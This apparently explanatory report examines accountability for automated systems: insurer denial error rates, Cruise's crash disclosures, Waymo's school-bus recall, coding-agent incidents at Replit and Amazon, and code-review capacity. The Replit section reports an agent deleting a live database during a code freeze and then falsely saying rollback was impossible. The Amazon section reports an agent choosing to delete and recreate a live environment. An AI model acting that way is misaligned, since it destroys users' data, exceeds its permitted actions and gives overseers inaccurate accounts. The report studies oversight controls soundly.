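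It is tempting to conclude that insurers get 80% or even 97% of their denials wrong. To see why this does not follow, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and o the share of those appeals that succeed. If every reversal corrects a mistake, the share of all denials shown to be wrong is

a × o

Assume also that the denials upheld on appeal were correct. The remaining share, 1 − a, went unchallenged, and anything from none to all of those denials could be wrong. The true error rate therefore lies between

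a × o and a × o + (1 − a)

With a = 0.12 and o = 0.8, the lower limit is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6%. The upper limit is 0.096 + 0.88 = 0.976, or 97.6%. Of the 3.2 million denials in 2023, about 307,000 were found to be wrong on appeal. Among the denials that were not appealed, anywhere from none to 2.8 million could also have been wrong.

The figures in the *Lokken* complaint leave an even wider range of possible error rates. It alleges that patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials and win about 90% of the time. If so, successful appeals show that at least 0.18% of denials (0.002 × 0.9) were wrong, but the true rate could be as high as 99.98%. The "90% error rate" is the success rate among the very few patients who appealed. Barrows, Hagood and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Humana uses the same 0.2% figure to argue that the insurer kept using a flawed tool because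 so few people would object.

The reversal rate depends on who appeals. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 120 of them and win 96, the reversal rate is 80%.

| | Appeals come mainly from patients with strong cases | Many patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed on appeal | 96 | 96 |
| Wrong denials among the 880 not appealed | 44 (5%) | 616 (70%) |
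| Error rate for all 1,000 denials | 14% | 71% |

Appeal statistics cannot show which of the two situations holds. Doctors may encourage the patients most likely to win to appeal, which would support the lower figure. The plaintiffs describe elderly, impaired people who lack the resources to appeal, which would support the higher one. The requirement to act by noon the next day makes their account plausible for nursing stays, but it isn't enough to estimate the actual figure.

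Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean the denial was wrong. A doctor may send test results that the insurer did not have when it denied the claim, in which case the denial was reasonable on the evidence at the time. An insurer may also pay a weak claim because a hearing would cost more. Conversely, appeal reviewers sometimes uphold a wrong denial.

A random sample of the unappealed denials would give a much better answer. Suppose the insurer in the example draws 300 of them at random from a large number issued over several years. Physicians from outside the company read each file without seeing the tool's estimate, and they find that 60 of the 300 patients should have had the care. The error rate among unappealed denials is then about 20%, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. If u stands for this rate, the rate for all denials is

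a × o + (1 − a) × u = 0.096 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.272

or about 27%, give or take four points. Reviewing 300 files reduces the possible range from 88 points to eight. The reviewers should record separately what the insurer knew on the day and what emerged later, since a denial that was wrong from the start points to a different fault from one that turned on a missing document.

The inspector general of the US health department did something close to this in a 2022 report, which examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not the patient had appealed. It found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, though 13% of several million denials still affects many patients. The sample came from one week in June 2019, a month before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so it provides no evidence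 about the tool.

The court in Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to identify the staff behind 300 denials. If the plaintiffs' experts could choose those cases at random and review the medical files, they could estimate how often the denials were wrong. But the order covers the names and contact details of the staff, and the surviving claims concern who made the decisions.

### Whether a physician's review is real

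UnitedHealth's defense depends on physicians exercising their own judgment, but an earlier dispute at another insurer, Cigna, shows that a physician can sign a denial with little review. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a Cigna program that flagged claims in which the diagnosis was not on a list of accepted reasons for the procedure. Cigna's doctors could then sign the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

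At that speed, the 300,000 reviews took doctors about 100 hours. They would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes each, the time the invented benefits clerk spent on his file. Every one of these refusals would satisfy a rule that requires only a physician's name.

Cigna replied that the program was simple software for matching codes, did not use AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. A denial after treatment could still leave the patient with the bill, but it could not cut that treatment short, as happens when a nursing stay ends because the insurer stops paying. The litigation continues, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California in late October to certify a class of 3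 million people.

Physicians who take their time may also defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect among 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed written cases with help from a biased model. The clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, and showing them an explanation of the model's output did not help much.

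These were experiments on diagnosis, in which the participants saw the machine's answer and had no insurer to satisfy, so they do not show how naviHealth's medical directors behave. They do suggest that a policy against relying on an estimate is weaker protection than keeping the estimate off the physician's screen. Access records should show which of the two naviHealth did. (Engineers who approve an AI agent's commands one after another face much the same temptation.)

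An insurer could also measure the tool's influence directly by hiding the estimate from a random half of its coordinators for three months. If denials clustered around the predicted discharge date only among patients whose coordinators saw the estimate, the tool would be affecting coverage, regardless of the policy. The insurer should also count how often medical directors approve the stays that coordinators refer to them. A rate near zero would be a reason to read a sample of the files.

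### Whether anyone must correct the tool

Current rules cover who may deny care in much more detail than what an insurer must do when reviewers keep reversing its denials.

In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient's condition before sending notice that coverage will end. UnitedHealth describes the same procedure, so the guidance would not settle the dispute over what happened in practice. CMS later proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI but left them out of the rule it adopted in April 2025.

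Insurers' committees must also review their policies on approving care at least once a year. From 2026, insurers must publish how many prior authorization requests they approve, deny and approve after an appeal. These totals cover all of a plan's decisions, so a plan could report a reversal rate of 80% without disclosing whether nH Predict or any other tool had contributed to the denials.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring insurers to learn from overturned denials. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool must consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, and revise it to improve accuracy and reliability. An insurer would struggle to do this well without considering overturned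 denials, but the law doesn't expressly require it to use them. The law also probably wouldn't help Lokken's family, because the Medicare Act overrides state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency.

The federal government is testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorization. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Private technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as many times as they need to. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests, although CMS's quality adjustments to their payments also give them some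 reason to avoid bad refusals. CMS's public description of the pilot does not include a requirement to change the software after a refusal is reversed.

Such a duty would need careful wording. If naviHealth retrained its tool only on successful appeals, the new data would mostly cover patients whose families could telephone by noon the next day. Ordinary updates could also reinforce mistaken estimates. If a plan stops paying on day 17 because of the estimate and the patient goes home, her 17-day stay enters the database as an example of how long such patients need. The next estimate would then look more accurate because of a denial that may have been wrong. To avoid these problems, naviHealth would have to mark the stays that ended because coverage ended, and add what independent reviewers found in a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

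## Driverless car crashes and the withdrawal of permits

Companies need a permit to run driverless cars in California, which regulators can take away. American insurers need no permit to use a tool such as nH Predict, so regulators have none to withdraw when reviewers keep reversing denials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls.

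Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California three weeks after a crash in San Francisco. The car's software had made a dangerous mistake, and Cruise had failed to tell its regulators about it.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

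Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but a software failure caused the dragging. Pulling over after a minor collision often makes sense because it clears the road. The software classified the impact as a side collision, for which pulling over was an acceptable response, and did not recognize that a person was under the car. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block, but it stopped when it detected interference with a tire.

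Most of what is known about the next few hours comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned with GM and filed with the CPUC. The car recorded enough data for an engineer to work out by 3:45 am that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and he posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am, but the system did not alert staff until 6:28 am, after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. More than 100 employees opened the incident database that held his photos, but its access log did not record who had looked at the photos.

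Around midday on 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cars that could make the same mistake stayed on the road in San Francisco for another three weeks.

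### What Cruise told regulators

By then Cruise had already briefed NHTSA and the DMV. Its staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 3 October | A clip that ended before the dragging | That the car stopped immediately after the impact |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | A video that kept freezing and that the presenter once paused at the impact; a full copy at 1:40 pm | Nothing |
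| DMV, 11:30 am | Probably the full video, with connection problems; a full copy on 13 October | Nothing |
| CPUC, 12:30 pm | Nothing (Cruise's employee says he offered the video, but the CPUC's analyst disagrees); a full copy on 19 October | Nothing by phone; its written answer on 19 October mentioned pulling over but not dragging |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | The full video, several times, without faults | Confirmed that the car had moved with her underneath when officials asked |

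According to notes from the meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel thought the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody mentioned the movement at the briefing. Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand accounts that an employee left the DMV meeting saying the company had "dodged a bullet".

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to the same deputy general counsel and others, but nobody added it. A week later the paralegal checked for news, misunderstood a colleague's reply about the woman's medical condition, and reported that there were "no updates". Cruise described the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

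The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved a second time, to pull over. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless operations on the grounds that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which hindered the DMV's assessment of the risk. To get its permission back, Cruise had to give the DMV an analysis of the cause, evidence that it had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data. It could still test cars with a safety driver.

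Cruise took about a month to correct the technical failure. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles and said that its new software would have kept the car still after the impact.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators for the disclosure failure. It found no evidence that staff had set out to mislead anyone. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. But Cruise and GM were its clients, and it did not interview any regulators.

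That finding is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted to prosecutors. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. That November, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and the CPUC $112,500, up from its first offer of $75,000. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by GM, and the suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and cut 24% of its staff within two months, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

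### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA had required Cruise's reports under an order it first issued in 2021. The version in force from 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to driverless cars and, under narrower rules, to systems that assist a human driver.

A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at some point during the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot avoid reporting because its software handed back control just before the impact. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* lists the main triggers as a death, a trip to hospital, or the involvement of a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For driverless cars, less serious crashes go into a monthly report. The same article says that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to propose a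 permanent rule.

The 2025 amendment kept this structure, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that it made some duties much lighter. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of the one day Cruise had. They no longer have to report driverless crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, according to the trade association ASA. NHTSA's chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the changes would let manufacturers spend "less time on unnecessary process".

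More time may produce more accurate reports, since a company often knows little on the first day. Extra time probably would not have helped in Cruise's case. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company filed its first report, yet both that report and the second one omitted it.

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files and warns that a crash can appear more than once if several companies report it. Companies have been able to ask NHTSA to withhold the written narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The loss of the narrative is serious because a row of data recording that a Cruise car hit and injured a pedestrian would not have shown that the car then dragged her.

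### Crash counts without mileage

The most common objection to these files is that they count crashes but not miles driven. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes in 6 million miles and another reports 10 in 200,000 miles. The first has six times as many crashes, but its rate is 10 per million miles, compared with 50 for the second. Comparisons with human drivers are even harder, because a robotaxi records every scrape and people often don't report theirs.

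One reply is to publish the mileage as well. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. It claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison.

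In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison leaves this out, although a careful driver might already have been going more slowly there.

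Another reply is that crash reports are useful even without a rate, because one report can reveal a fault that every car shares. The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than 5 million miles. Vogt relied on this sort of record when he kept the fleet running, but it was no evidence that the software would behave safely the next time someone was under a car.

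### Waymo's school bus recall

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Passing one without hitting anybody is not a crash, so companies do not have to report it under NHTSA's order. The evidence against Waymo came largely from outside the company. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses.

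Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

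Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall covering those 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the Austin school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, so Waymo had not linked at least eight of them to the fault. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the district described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

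On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service.

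Waymo had first recalled its software in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Later recalls followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains.

### Did the software fix work?

The update did not stop the violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports a total of 24 violations, the latest four on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

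The January violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus, which was loading children, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update may well have corrected the original fault, but it could not prevent a worker's mistake. The car relied on one person's answer, without the kind of second check that the EU AI Act normally requires for biometric matches.

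On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check formally whether a recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

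NHTSA's finding is another raw count, so it may be less damning than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

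Austin's public figures are too small to settle whether violations became less frequent. The district recorded 20 violations from mid-August to 1 December, or a little over one a week. It recorded four in the next six weeks, but that period included the Christmas holiday, so the rate was about one per school week. Waymo said in January that it had seen an improvement, but these figures do not clearly show one.

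Waymo's record since March is more encouraging, but that period includes the summer break, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. A better test would count, for each software version, how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they passed one illegally, and check the counts against footage from the buses. Waymo told a local station that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, so it presumably has much of this data. If its cars had met 10,000 stopped buses without a violation, the true violation rate would very probably be below 3 in 10,000 (for zero events in n trials, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n). Investigators should also record the cause of each violation, because a remote worker's mistake needs a different remedy from a software fault.

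How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers is also unclear. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses, and only 24 of them went to Waymo. But an assistant chief of the district's police pointed out that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. That comparison is fairer to Waymo if its fleet counts as one driver than if each car counts separately, since all the cars use much the same software and a citation to one should lead to a correction in all of them.

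### What permits and recalls make possible

A company that owns its fleet can apply what it learns from one incident to every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, whereas successful appeals against Robodebt debts and insurance denials did not lead to such broad changes. A fleet owner can spread a mistake just as quickly, as Waymo did with its September release, which is a good reason to install updates in stages and watch the first cars closely.

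Regulators can also narrow a permit without withdrawing it. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars but let it keep testing with safety drivers, who could prevent a car from moving off with someone underneath. The Austin school district proposed a similar limit when it asked Waymo not to operate during certain hours. Howarth would put this kind of limit in a capability envelope. But the district had not issued Waymo's permission to operate, so it could only ask. Waymo could reasonably answer that some of its passengers would switch to human drivers, who also pass school buses. The request was still proportionate while violations continued, because it applied only when children were using the buses.

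A recall leaves a public document that gives the cause of a fault, the dates and software versions affected, the number of vehicles, and the remedy. The district, reporters and NHTSA could compare later violations with the date Waymo said it had finished the repair. For the invented benefits office, the equivalent would be a public notice that the tool had counted severance pay as wages between certain dates, with the number of claims affected and the date of the correction. Claimants who had never appealed could then ask for a review.

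Recall reports have weaknesses too. The company writes its own account of the cause, and Waymo filed this one more than three weeks after finishing the update. Frequent updates also make a remedy harder to check. Waymo had almost a year to change the software again before NHTSA opened its query, so tests on its current cars may reveal little about the November 2025 version. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo says it favors further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. Until regulators settle that, they will need companies to keep each version and record which one was running in every incident.

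## Coding agents that damaged live systems at Replit and Amazon

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software, and it can often run commands on live systems, where people use that software. Waymo had to file a public report on its school bus fault, with dates and software versions, but software companies rarely have to publish anything similar when a coding agent damages a live system. So most of what outsiders know about the failures at Replit and Amazon comes from a customer's posts, leaked documents and the companies' own statements. Replit's chief executive accepted that its product should have made the damage impossible, whereas Amazon blamed human error.

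### The deletion at Replit

Replit lets people build an app by describing what they want to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app for its members. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held records on 1,206 executives and profiles of about 1,200 companies.

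Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). But these were instructions to a language model, and Replit's software did not block commands that broke them. SaaStr says users had no way to enforce a freeze on the platform. The test and live versions of the app also shared a database, which Lemkin's team had not realized, so the agent could reach the live data while it worked on the test version.

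The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) quotes later messages in which the agent described this as panic and "a catastrophic failure on my part". Those messages are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible but false explanation of its behavior. A log of the commands and their results would be much better evidence.

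The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback did work. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known what he knows now. In an institution, someone who has restored a backup should answer questions about whether data can be recovered.

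### What Replit changed

Two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started to separate test and live databases automatically. He also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without risk to the code. By 1 August, Replit (2025) had given the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen so users could more easily tell the two databases apart.

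According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can view a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of the live system. It applies the changes only after the user approves them.

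Replit therefore narrowed what the agent may do for every customer, much as Waymo could update its whole fleet. A user can still approve a change without understanding it. If she renames a column and does not confirm the rename when Replit asks, the data in that column is lost. An app may also use another company's database, which the documentation doesn't describe as having the same protection. Under an older arrangement, a copied app shared its database with the original, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in June 2026. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze, but the separation of the databases protects live data even when an agent breaks the freeze.

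### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's first reported incident happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A repost of the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the person running them. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

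Amazon disputes the cause and the importance of the event. In its public reply, it blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also called AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon does confirm that access to live systems now requires peer review.

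The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but too little is public to know whether it did.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. During the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported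 that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

The two sides also disagree about the rules that followed. Fortune (2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each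 change and get two reviews before deployment. This rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it covers every change, with or without AI, but the reported senior sign-off rule is much harder to reconcile with that denial.

### Whether a person or a tool caused the failure

Amazon's and the newspaper's explanations of the December incident may both be correct. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to do so to complete its task. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but its public statements give no figures on how likely an engineer would have been to do so.

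Amazon could compare incidents per thousand changes with and without AI assistance, for changes of similar size and risk. It would need a record of which changes had AI help. The wiki incident would be easy to miss, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice and the tool wrote no code. The missing line in the briefing note also matters, because a manager who doesn't see AI listed as a factor has little reason to look for a pattern.

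The label also affects what the company fixes. If Amazon records the December event as a misconfigured role, it will look for other roles that are too broad. If it records that an agent had all of its operator's permissions, it may decide to give agents fewer permissions than the engineers who run them. Doing both would be sensible.

Replit sells its product to people who may never have managed a database, so it can't reasonably rely on them to discover that the test data and the live data are the same. This is true even though Lemkin could be blamed for trusting the agent's answer about rollback when the guide said otherwise.

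### Which controls would have helped

Five ordinary software controls, all older than coding agents, are relevant to these events. The table gives a judgment on each, based on the public accounts. The last column covers only the incident that Amazon links to an AI tool.

| Control | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 | Amazon retail, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments: people and agents try out changes on a copy, away from live data | Would have stopped it | Only if the engineer had tried the change on a copy first | Possibly, if a test had exposed the bad advice |
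| Least privilege: each person or agent has only the access the task needs | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Could have limited the damage |
| Approval before irreversible actions: the software holds a deletion until a person agrees | Would probably have stopped it | Might have, if the engineer had read the request carefully | Unlikely, because the engineer believed the advice |
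| Second-person review: someone other than the author checks the change | Only if Lemkin had a colleague who understood databases | Would probably have stopped it | Only if the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date |
| Tested rollback: staff have practiced restoring the system | Would have limited the loss and the confusion | Could have shortened the interruption | Could have shortened the disruption |

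The first two controls don't depend on anyone noticing a problem at the critical moment. An agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction in capital letters. These controls are less useful against the bad advice at Amazon, because the engineer presumably had good reason to have access. The obvious remedy there was to correct or remove the old wiki page, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

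Approval works only if the software enforces it, as Aegis does when it holds a call for a reviewer. Lemkin had asked the agent to get his approval, but only in the conversation. The request must also give the reviewer enough information to decide. "Allow database command?" is nearly useless. A better request for Lemkin's app would have been "Delete 1,206 executive records from the LIVE database? The backup has never been tested successfully." He would almost certainly have refused. The company should store each answer in a record that nobody can alter without detection.

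### More changes than people can review

Amazon's confirmed remedy was peer review, and the disputed one was review by senior staff. Both depend on reviewers having time to read what they approve. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

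A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
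|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without a written comment rose from a little over half to about 70%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read the changes they approved silently, since small and tidy changes may need no comment, but the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

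The quality measures did not get worse, which is the strongest evidence against alarm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't capture outages, slower damage or code that becomes hard to maintain. A single deleted database would barely affect a reversal rate over nearly 200,000 pull requests.

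This was one enthusiastic company, and other studies have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little previous ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Amazon's reported sign-off rule would instead have increased scrutiny of junior engineers' changes.

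Reviewing finished code is different from approving an agent's commands while it works. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. The next month Anthropic said that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, and linked this to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them.

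A 93% approval rate is as ambiguous as the physicians' signatures on insurance denials, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. The figures on interruptions are more encouraging, because they suggest that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. That is probably a better use of their attention than approving every file it opens. But people can't interrupt an action that finishes too quickly, and an agent can delete a database before anybody has read the command.

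### Reviewer hours and approval by risk level

Review time runs out quickly. At a hypothetical company, ten reviewers each spend six hours a week reviewing, or 60 hours in total. If they receive 200 changes a week, they can spend an average of 18 minutes on each.

The company then adopts coding agents, and its figures grow in the same proportions as in the study by He and colleagues. It now has 620 changes a week and 15 reviewers, who have 90 hours between them. If they review everything, each change gets

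90 × 60 ÷ 620 ≈ 8.7 minutes

To spend 18 minutes on each change, the company would need 186 hours of review a week, or 31 reviewers. With 15 reviewers, it can review 300 changes properly and has to decide what to do about the other 320. If it doesn't, the reviewers will skim to get through them all.

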